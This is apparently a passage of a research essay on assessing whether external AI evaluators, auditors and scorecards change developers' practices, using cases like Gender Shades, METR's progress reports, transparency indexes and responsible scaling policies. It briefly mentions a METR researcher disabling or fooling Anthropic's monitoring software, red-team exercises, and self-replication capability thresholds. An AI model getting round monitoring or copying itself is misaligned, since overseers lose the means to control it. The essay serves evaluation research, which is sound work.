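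Who chooses the witnesses also matters, because an organisation asked for names will tend to suggest people friendly to it. In one exercise in Cambodia, each partner organisation nominated two or three people and the evaluators picked one at random, which doesn't help much if all the nominees are friendly. The evaluation of a programme funded by the Dutch foreign ministry is a better model, because the evaluators found the witnesses themselves. The programme had accumulated 1,700 outcome statements, and the evaluators concentrated on outcomes for which it claimed high significance and a large contribution. They also gave an opinion on whether the programme's contribution had been necessary and whether it had been sufficient.

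Few people in AI evaluation are both informed and independent. SecureBio and Daniel Kang also reviewed the gpt-oss tests, so they may know what OpenAI's reviewers asked for, but they probably don't know why its engineers did what they did. The engineers know, but they work for a company that benefits from appearing to have listened, and they may need its permission to talk. A former employee would be freer to speak, but may have a fading memory or a grievance. An outcome harvest in this field would probably confirm that many changes happened, but far less often that an intermediary contributed to them.

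Organisations are also less likely to remember and record the harm they did. Wilson-Grau and Britt therefore have harvesters ask directly for negative outcomes, and warn organisations that an entirely positive list may look unconvincing. For an AI evaluator, a negative outcome might be that a developer dropped one of its own tests because it was relying on the evaluator's. Wilson-Grau and Britt also count a decision not to act as an outcome, which would include a developer quietly shelving a dangerous feature.

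### Interviews that conceal the subject

Employees asked whether a particular evaluator was helpful are more likely to say yes, out of politeness. Interviewers can avoid this by hiding what the interview is about.

Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes a method developed during a campaign for universal preschool in California. The researchers interviewed "bellwethers", influential people whose jobs required them to follow many political issues. The bellwethers knew the interview would cover education policy for children, but not that preschool was the subject. The researchers first asked for the top three issues on the state's policy agenda, then narrowed their questions to preschool, including who its main advocates and opponents were. Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* adds that at least some interviewees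 should have no connection with the issue.

An interviewer studying an AI evaluator's influence could conceal the evaluator's identity rather than the topic. The interviewer would tell safety staff, product managers and security engineers at several developers only that the interview was about changes in testing, then ask for the three biggest changes of the past year and what had prompted each. The interviewer would name the evaluator only at the end, if at all. If four people who hadn't conferred all traced the same new test to the same outside report, they probably wouldn't be crediting it out of politeness.

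An interviewee's silence about an organisation would be less informative than a mention. People remember famous organisations and large changes, so a head of safety might never mention a quick repair such as the one that followed CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent. Interviewees may also guess who is being assessed, because the field is small. People with no connection to a developer can say something about shared norms but very little about patches.

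Telling interviewees what the interview is about has advantages too. The Harvard Family Research Project also describes an evaluation of a tobacco-control centre, for which the Lewin Group interviewed almost 70 leaders in the field by telephone. Many already knew the centre's work, and some were critics of it. People who know the work can discuss particular decisions in detail, and a critic who acknowledges that the centre changed something is much more credible than an ally who says the same.

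### What auditors and red teamers report

Outcome harvesting starts from changes that happened, so it reveals little about findings that led to none. Auditors can say more about those findings. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed leaders in the field. Fifty-six respondents had worked on an audit. They mostly examined systems such as hiring software, often for bias, and the survey predates the current market for testing the most advanced models.

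Of the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make. Companies could still have adopted a large share of the recommendations, because one refusal is enough to put an auditor in the 80%. If companies accepted each recommendation with an independent probability of 90%, an auditor who had made 15 recommendations would have a 79% chance of at least one refusal.

Of 43 auditors asked, 28 (65%) said they had no commitment from the audited company to address their findings within a set time. Slightly more than half said they could not require changes before deployment. Some companies preferred not to look for problems. An internal audit lead at a social media company said colleagues reasoned that if they investigated their data, they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

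Auditors who admit that clients ignored them are speaking against their own interest in one way, but they are also supporting the case for giving auditors more power, and 95% of the survey's respondents wanted the law to require audits. Their answers are also hard to check. Of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link to their methods, only seven supplied any documentation, and four linked to results.

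The survey also found that 89% of respondents agreed, strongly or somewhat, that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. Most respondents had never carried out an audit, so this is largely the opinion of researchers and advocates. If they're right, a confidential report has little influence by itself, and a developer that acts on one may be responding to the risk of a leak or bad press.

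For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work on generative AI. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then, a finding that cast doubt on the basic design threatened the schedule. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. On another project, testers got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused its sensors. Managers ordered them to stop, and the defenders could not repair the flaw.

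These accounts suggest that the most serious findings can be the least likely to lead to a fix, because acting on them takes the most resources. The gpt-oss log is consistent with that, since the changes OpenAI listed were all near the bottom of the ladder. But Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' contacts, more than half of the testers had under a year's experience, and only two worked for independent red-teaming companies. The managers also did not give their side of these disputes. So although the study is good evidence of how a company can suppress a finding, it provides very little evidence of how often OpenAI or Google does so.

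An engineer at an e-commerce company said it did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out. His remark deserves extra weight because it reflects badly on his employer. Anonymity made this easier to admit, but he had little reason to invent it.

There is less evidence from the people who receive audit findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes hour-long interviews with four e-commerce practitioners, who worked through real audit records and discussed what else they would need to know before acting. Their answers can help auditors write better reports, but four interviews are too few to establish how often companies act on those reports.

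### METR's claims about itself

METR's regular progress reports to its supporters contain hardly any examples of developers changing course because of METR, although METR has an obvious incentive to describe success in them. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR asks for funding on the order of $5 million for each of three lines of work.

| Period | Work METR highlighted | Change in a developer's practice that METR claimed |
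|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | Testing GPT-5 before release | None |
| September–November 2025 | Reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report and OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | "Support" for companies' safety policies, with no specific edit named |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Research on monitoring and on measuring AI abilities | None |
| March–June 2026 | Assessing risks from internal models at four companies | None |

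METR praises its own work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for the summer calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward" and lists 13 media outlets that had covered METR. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for the spring calls its Frontier Risk Report the "most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risk from AI development so far. But these claims are about outputs, attention and access. METR did not tell its supporters whether Anthropic had repaired the monitoring software that a METR researcher disabled or fooled.

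Confidentiality could explain why METR mostly didn't advertise documented changes, and so could a belief that donors care more about research. But METR had good reason to advertise them, which suggests that it had few it could both prove and publish. METR's count of its adopted gpt-oss recommendations is lower than OpenAI's and easier to believe, because a higher count would have made both organizations look better.

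Evaluators' statements are also somewhat more credible when the evaluators admit problems with their own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the winter says that METR's method of measuring how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable, and that its newly expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy for the best models. Apollo has admitted coming to doubt its own advice on Claude Opus 4, and AISI published the details of its failed hacking tests. These admissions do not show that the evaluators influenced anyone.

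### From pilots to access inside companies

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in the first half of 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, and some people concluded that someone was now auditing the developers. METR's most useful testimony about its influence is its denial of this in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, that provided no meaningful oversight.

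METR's denial is far stronger evidence than a developer's statement that outsiders had examined its model, because an organisation seeking money and access would normally let a flattering mistake stand. METR did have some reason to correct this one, since people might have blamed it for dangers it had never been in a position to report.

In 2024 an outside critic argued that the leading companies were barely using external evaluators. The only recent case of pre-release access the critic could find on the public record was Google DeepMind sharing a model with the UK's institute. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, which is consistent with the critic's claim.

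However, the critic had missed that Google gave several outside groups weeks of access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the ability to turn off its safety filters. Google had disclosed this deep in a technical report. A critic without access has no relationship with the company to protect, but can easily mistake poor disclosure for a lack of testing. That risk remains, since analyses cited by Brundage and colleagues suggest that reporting on outside assessments has got worse.

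The 2024 complaint is now out of date. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that by January 2026 leading companies increasingly relied on external results when deciding whether a model was safe to deploy. In spring 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Developers still mostly set the terms of independent evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that such evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that disputes over publishing already threaten the independence of the evaluators working inside them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their co-authors belong to other evaluation organisations and want the field to cover ordinary uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, so they would benefit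 if policymakers shared their doubts about the current arrangements. Their description of who controls access is easier to accept than their predictions, because *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also finds that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

Developers' control over access to their models affects testimony. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has reason to be tactful about a developer that ignored its findings. Evaluators with a secure right to publish could name the findings that led to no change. None of METR's four progress reports identifies such findings.

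## Before-and-after comparisons with companies that were not audited

Outsiders can check for themselves whether a publicly sold AI product became safer or fairer by testing it before and after an audit. An improvement alone is weak evidence that the audit had an effect, because AI products tend to improve anyway. Comparing the product with similar ones that were not audited can help separate the audit's effect from ordinary progress.

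Suppose researchers send the same harmful requests to two companies' chatbots in January and again in September. In between, an auditor publishes a critical report on one of the companies. The invented figures are the share of requests each chatbot complies with.

| Company | January | September | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Unaudited | 38% | 28% | 10 points |

The unaudited company's fall of 10 points serves as an estimate of what would have happened at the audited company without the report. The report then gets credit for the other 15. This method is called difference-in-differences:

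Effect = (audited before − audited after) − (unaudited before − unaudited after)

The method assumes that without the audit both companies would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can check this directly. If the audited company had already planned a bigger upgrade than its rival, some of the 15 points are due to the upgrade. Several rounds of testing before the audit would help, because two companies that had improved at the same rate for years would probably have continued to do so. The assumption is less plausible when the starting levels are far apart, because a chatbot that complies with 5% of requests cannot improve by 10 points. The method also assumes that the audit did not influence the unaudited company.

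### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known attempt at such a comparison in AI concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru collected more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliaments, with far more women and dark-skinned people than the usual test sets, and had a dermatologic surgeon help grade skin tone. In May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, owned by the Chinese company Megvii. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports error rates of at most 0.8% for light-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

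IBM, Microsoft and Face++ received the Gender Shades audit on 19 December 2017, with their names left out. The New York Times covered the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested two companies that the original audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos. The error rates below are for darker-skinned women.

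| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 17.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 19.3 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 points |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.37% | Unknown |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.50% | Unknown |

Across all faces, the three audited companies' error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Buolamwini was assessing the impact of her own audit, but she used a measurement, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than a recollection does, though it still leaves some. For example, IBM ran its own replica of the test and got an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, because it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident.

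### The missing baseline

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the study lacks a "before" figure for that group and has only three of the four numbers the formula needs. It includes a before-and-after comparison of three companies and a single measurement of the other two, taken at the end.

This matters because the snapshot is compatible with very different histories. The audited companies' error fell by 22.5 points on average. How much of that counts as the audit's effect depends on where Amazon and Kairos started:

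| Assumed error at Amazon and Kairos in May 2017 | Their average fall | Estimated effect of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in August 2018 | 0 points | 22.5 points |
| 34.7%, as at IBM | 7.8 points | 14.7 points |
| 50%, no better than a coin toss | 23.1 points | −0.6 points |

The effect disappears only if both companies were selling software that did no better than guessing on these faces. Two of the audited products were wrong about 46% of the time for women with the very darkest skin, so this is possible, but it is unlikely. A positive effect therefore looks probable. Its size is unknown, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot conclude how fast the untargeted products were improving.

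The two comparison companies were also an odd choice. Amazon was included because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades. In May 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) published a coalition letter about Amazon's software to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. Buolamwini emailed Bezos that summer, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). If any of this had already led either company to improve, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

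### Rival explanations

Some of the improvement may have come from ordinary upgrades. The two tests were fifteen months apart, but the companies knew about the audit for only the last eight, so anything they improved between May and December 2017 would look like a response to a paper they hadn't seen. Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told the MIT Media Lab around the time of publication that his team had worked on the new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, the work began about half a year before IBM received the paper. He added that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions, including her benchmark, so the audit may have influenced how IBM finished or checked a model that was coming anyway.

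The case for crediting the audit is stronger at Microsoft. In June 2018 the company announced that it had expanded its training data and begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age. It presented the update as a response to recent concerns about the disparity the audit had measured. A routine upgrade would be less likely to match the audit's finding so closely. Microsoft may have learned of the audit in more than one way, since Gebru was a researcher there by the time the paper came out.

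Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and least for lighter-skinned men, but this is little evidence of a targeted repair. A general upgrade would have produced much the same pattern, because the software was already right more than 99% of the time for lighter-skinned men and had almost no room to improve.

The audit was designed to name companies publicly, so press coverage of its results is better seen as one of the ways it worked than as a rival explanation for the companies' changes. Separating the two still matters to an evaluator who reports in confidence, because all three new versions came out after the New York Times article and the study can't show what a private report would have achieved. However, Puri told the Insurance Journal that he had replied to Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away".

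**Tuning to the test.** The auditors did not share their photographs with any company between the two rounds. But their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, as IBM's replica shows, so a company could have raised its score without making its product more accurate on other faces. Testing the product on different faces would show whether this happened.

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) did this in *Saving Face*, using 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. They tested products from Microsoft, Amazon (which a published audit had also targeted by then) and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had included. They also tested how well each product guessed age, which the audits hadn't examined. Each figure is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served of four groups defined by sex and skin tone.

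| Company | Gap on gender | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Microsoft's improvement evidently carried over to new faces. The age results help test the suspicion that big companies simply build better products than small ones. If that explained their narrow gaps on gender, Microsoft and Amazon should also have beaten Clarifai on age, but they did much worse. They seem to have fixed the gender problem that the auditors had published about without fixing the related problem with age. However, this is one snapshot of three companies, and age is harder to guess than gender.

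Amazon's recovery may be a second success for the auditors, who named the company in January 2019, but the timing leaves the cause unclear. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, Amazon said it had released a new version in November 2018, after the retest but before publication, and that internal tests on 12,000 images showed no significant difference in gender accuracy. Raji and colleagues say an update followed the disclosure. No outside measurement distinguishes the November version from that update, so the gap may have closed because of publication, Buolamwini's email to Bezos, or the ordinary release schedule.

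### How long the improvement lasted

Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), who had no part in the original audit, returned to the celebrity photographs in *Two-Face* and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's accuracy on gender had fallen by less than one percentage point. The improvement had lasted two years on that task and with those faces.

The improvement held up less well elsewhere. On a more varied set of 7,000 photographs covering seven ethnic groups, Microsoft's software identified gender correctly only about 80% of the time, with a gap of 20.2 points between Latina women and Black men. Some of that gap comes from the test, since the highest and lowest scores among fourteen groups lie further apart than those among four. Face++'s results are harder to explain this way. On clear studio portraits, its accuracy for Black women was 21.25 points below that for its best-served groups,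 while Microsoft's gap was under one point. Face++ had improved the most in 2018, but its improvement may have carried over least to other photographs.

Jaiswal and colleagues also found that accuracy in estimating age had fallen by 17 points at Amazon and 21 at Microsoft since 2019, and they speculate that fixing one task had harmed another. I would not rely on this comparison, because both teams allowed an eight-year margin of error but may not have applied it in the same way.

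The audit had at least one effect that its authors regretted. IBM responded to the shortage of dark-skinned faces in its data by assembling a database of a million images from the photo site Flickr, without the consent of the photographers or the people pictured. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law was in place. These changes went far beyond improving error rates. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, so it probably contributed, but the nationwide protest movement was a much larger cause than any present in 2018.

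### Which audits lead to change

Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to audits in general. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It covers 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies, and notes what changed as a result.

Journalism had the best results. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup led to regulatory action, lawsuits and changes at large technology companies, and helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups and some lawyers also got results, often through the courts. Foxglove, a British nonprofit, helped get the algorithm that had set students' A-level grades scrapped. The effects of academic papers were mostly unclear, with Gender Shades among the exceptions,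 and those of the three consultancies were mostly unclear or unstated. HireVue, which sells hiring software, stopped using facial analysis after paying for an audit, but by then a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect depends more on its goals, targets and communication than on its timing or who conducts it. Audits that name a specific company and make specific demands are more effective.

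The ranking is weaker than it looks. The survey covers every qualifying academic paper that could be found but only two of the most prominent journalism outlets, which probably favors journalism. It also counts media coverage as a kind of impact, and journalists get coverage almost by definition. None of these audits included a comparison with unaudited companies, so the survey records changes that followed audits but does not establish that the audits caused them.

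One of its lessons does apply to evaluators of advanced AI. Most of them work by agreement with the developer and keep much of what they find confidential, so they are more like the consultancies than ProPublica. Their effects may be just as large, but will be harder for outsiders to see.

### Repeated tests of chatbots

Public chatbots are easy to test twice, but few auditors have done so in a way that measures change. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC came closest. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answered questions about the news. Then 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The second study used the same criteria as the first, and the journalists who graded the answers didn't know which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

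Results from 22 broadcasters aren't comparable with results from one, so the EBU compared only the BBC's answers across the two rounds. The share of those answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

The improvement is real and soundly measured, but it is almost no evidence of the BBC's influence. Developers updated their models repeatedly in those eight months, and the study has no unaudited assistant to show how much the answers would have improved anyway. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* explains that the broadcasters want to keep testing on a rolling basis. They could learn more if they also tested an assistant they had never named, or a type of question they had never written about.

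Other recent tests are first rounds. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, which chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the time. A second round would need new stories, because fact-checkers would have had a year to work on the old ones, and the new stories might not be equally hard. Answers may also vary from day to day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. A tester who asks each question once per round could mistake that variation for progress.

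### Why the design is hard to use on advanced AI

The most stubborn problem is the small number of companies. Raji and Buolamwini tested five companies in August 2018, and the three that had been audited had the three lowest error rates. If the audit had done nothing and every ranking had been equally likely, that would still have happened one time in ten. No other ranking of three audited companies and two others would have been stronger evidence that the audit worked. If an evaluator examined five of six leading AI developers and the sixth improved least, chance alone would produce that result one time in six.

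There are also hardly any developers left to compare with. METR has already studied internal models at four leading developers, and all six companies behind the White House accord are due to hire auditors. A developer that stays outside such arrangements probably differs in other ways too, such as how much it cares about safety. If so, there is little reason to expect that the two groups' practices would have changed in the same way without audits.

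Advanced AI models also change too quickly for this kind of comparison, whereas a face-analysis product in 2018 was recognisably the same after an update. A developer may replace its model within months with one that has different training, abilities and safeguards, and these differences could be much larger than any effect an evaluator had. The developer may already have trained the next model before an evaluator finishes its report on the current one.

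Even a good comparison company is likely to be affected by its rival's audit, because developers read each other's system cards, hire each other's staff and use the same published tests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. An analyst who treated Anthropic as the unaffected comparison would have subtracted the improvements that OpenAI's disclosure prompted. The more the comparison company learns from an audit, the less credit the auditor gets. In the chatbot example at the start of this section, suppose that 6 of the unaudited company's 10 points came from reading the report on its rival. Ordinary progress was then only 4 points, and the report's true effect on the audited company was 21 points, but the formula still gives 15. It also leaves out the 6 points that the unaudited company gained from the report.

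The comparison of gender with age suggests a way around some of these problems, because it can be made within a single company and doesn't need an unaudited one. Suppose an outside group measured how well a developer's models resisted many kinds of misuse over several releases, and evaluators had reported on only some of those kinds. If resistance improved much faster for the kinds they had reported on, general progress in the models would be a poor explanation. The comparison could still mislead, since evaluators tend to look where the developer is already worried, and engineers who rush to fix an examined weakness may neglect the others.

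## Scorecards and published safety policies followed over time

Some intermediaries influence developers slowly, by grading them in public year after year or by drafting an idea and trying to persuade them to write it into their policies. This work leaves dated scores and successive versions of documents, which anyone can compare. But over several years, new laws, competitors and staff changes also affect the companies, and the graders may change how they grade.

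### Transparency scores since 2023

A team led by researchers at Stanford launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of the original indicators was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for work on its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the index changed over three editions.

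| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The index team | The companies | 7 companies; the team for the other 6 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

In 2024 the team asked companies to write reports on their own practices, then published them. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used to train their main models. For three smaller developers, new information accounted for about half of their points.

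The case for crediting these disclosures to the index is unusually strong, because companies made them in reports written only because the index team asked for them. A company might have published its training figures anyway, but few would have volunteered a report on the same 100 topics. Wan and colleagues add that some companies set up internal processes for preparing the reports, though this is the team's own account of its influence. The changes were modest. Some companies earned points by explaining that they used no human labour to create training data, which was useful for the public to know but did not change the model.

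The 21-point rise in the average score is weaker evidence than the new disclosures. The team chose the ten companies it scored in 2023, but the fourteen it scored in 2024 had all agreed to submit reports, and companies willing to do that are probably more open to begin with.

In 2025 the scoring process again changed the scores. After the team sent out its first results, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 to 41. Some of the gain came from new disclosures and some from companies pointing out information that the team had missed, so not all of it reflected greater public disclosure. A few points also came from the team making its scoring more consistent.

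Much of the fall from 58 to 41 may come from changes to the index rather than a loss of openness. The team made several indicators stricter. Previously, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same general description in both years would therefore lose the point.

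The mix of companies changed too. Only seven submitted reports in 2025, half as many as in 2024, and the team researched six others itself. Averaging the published scores gives about 54 for the seven and about 25 for the six. The average for companies that submitted reports was only about four points lower than in 2024, despite the stricter indicators.

Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and no change of definition can explain that. Six companies' scores fell between the two editions, by 2 points at Amazon and by as much as 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. The large falls are harder to attribute to the new indicators, because every company faced the same ones, but Mistral had also stopped submitting a report.

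Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fair but would leave out nearly everything the index measures. It would be better to score the reports companies submitted in 2024 against the 2025 indicators, so that the team could separate changes in disclosure from changes in the indicators.

The drop in participation also limits the index's influence. Ten of the 23 companies the team contacted in 2025 declined or did not reply, and were not scored. One said its staff were too busy. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one, since the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all finished in the middle. If they are right, public grading works well for getting companies to catch up with their rivals but poorly for getting them to go further. It evidently has little effect on some companies, since xAI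 and Midjourney each scored 14.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators, partly through a survey of the companies, and seven experts use it to grade each company in six areas. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June.

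| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Points in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. OpenAI's lower grade means very little. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, a C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If the six areas count equally, a single expert grading OpenAI one notch higher in three of them would have kept it at C+.

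There is hardly any evidence that the grades have changed companies' behaviour. The institute lists recent progress, such as Google DeepMind extending its safety framework to manipulation and to the use of models inside the company, but does not say that any of it was a response to an earlier grade, or quote a company saying so. It does mention another likely cause, the legal deadlines that were approaching in the US and the EU when the companies updated their frameworks.

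The next edition could provide better evidence because the institute now makes specific recommendations to each company. It wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. If either company did this without a law requiring it, the institute could plausibly claim credit, though it would still have to rule out the influence of other critics who had asked for the same change.

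The research group SaferAI assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 fixed, weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). Applying the same criteria to a later version of a framework would show exactly which clause had raised or lowered the score, which is much harder to determine from an expert panel's overall grade. But SaferAI assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do, so a company could improve its rating by drafting a better document without changing anything else.

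### Where safety frameworks came from

METR's claim to have helped propose safety frameworks goes back to 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state which dangerous abilities it could handle with its current protections, and to stop increasing its models' abilities if they went beyond that. A good policy would have five parts:

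- limits on the abilities the developer was prepared to handle;
- the protections it needed at each stage;
- tests to give early warning that a model was approaching a limit;
- a planned response, including a pause if protections fell behind;
- accountability, including opportunities for outsiders to criticise the policy.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy within about eight months. Their own documents give METR different amounts of credit.

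| Developer and date | What it says it owes to METR | Other influences it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The framework "inspired our approach"; "substantial advice and collaboration" | Government proposals in the UK, EU and US; US safety levels for biology laboratories |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A link to METR's proposal as an example of other organisations' work | Its voluntary commitments of July 2023 |
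| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Thanks for "contributing their expertise" | UK government guidance; Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies |

Anthropic's testimony is the strongest. Anthropic (2023) said in its policy that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and in the announcement it credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. Anthropic had some reason not to write this, since it could have presented itself as the inventor. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government, has a different emphasis. It praises the government for advocating such policies, attributes the publication of Anthropic's own to a wish to see every leading developer adopt one, and doesn't mention ARC Evals. These accounts are compatible, but reading only one of them would give a skewed idea of the policy's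 origins.

METR's influence on OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognises other organisations for "contributing to action in this space" but does not thank anyone at METR for help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the framework's structure as similar to METR's outline. OpenAI may have borrowed that structure or arrived at a similar one while trying to meet its commitments to the White House.

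Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lies between the two. It thanks METR directly but also cites the British government, Anthropic and OpenAI. The third version still cites all four, which suggests that Google DeepMind saw METR as one of several sources.

#### What dates and wording can establish

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR (then ARC Evals) published its proposal. Comparing only those dates would wrongly rule METR out as an influence on the policy, because the relevant date is when Anthropic's staff first encountered the idea, and METR had been advising them before either document appeared.

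Dates are more useful against a claim that Anthropic followed the British government's written guidance. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with a list of best practices that the UK's technology department produced in October 2023. The policy came first, so the finished list can't explain any resemblance. Anthropic could still have seen drafts, or British officials could have learned from Anthropic or ARC Evals. In its proposal, METR mentions that it had been consulting several parties and refers to a speech by the British technology secretary, so some of the "government pressure" on developers may have resulted from METR's own work.

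Shared wording is good evidence of influence only if it is unusual. Almost any policy on dangerous AI would include some tests and some safeguards. Suppose a developer would include them 95% of the time if it had drawn on METR's proposal and 80% of the time if it hadn't. Finding them would raise the probability of influence from 50% to only 54%. Finding an odd phrase that would appear 30% of the time with influence and 1% of the time without it would raise the probability from 50% to 97%.

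The best candidate for such a phrase is "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's name for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Google DeepMind's first framework has a threshold for a model capable of "acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain additional copies of itself". OpenAI's framework has one for a model that can survive and replicate in the wild. METR specialised in testing for this ability, so the resemblance may reflect its influence. However, by METR's own account, several companies had already promised the White House that summer that they would test for "self-replication", so both thresholds could have come from that commitment instead.

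The idea later faded. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats that twelve companies' policies cover, and only the entry for Magic, a start-up, includes autonomous replication and adaptation. The exact match in wording suggests that Magic took the term from METR, directly or through someone else, but it doesn't show that METR was the reason Magic wrote a policy.

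METR's comparison also identifies nine elements common to many of the policies. All twelve policies include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven promise tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities. These counts do not show that METR's design spread to twelve companies, because METR chose the categories partly because they fitted the earliest policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) began by describing what Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies had in common. A company can also count as having an element even if its version is weak.

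#### Shared people and government pressure

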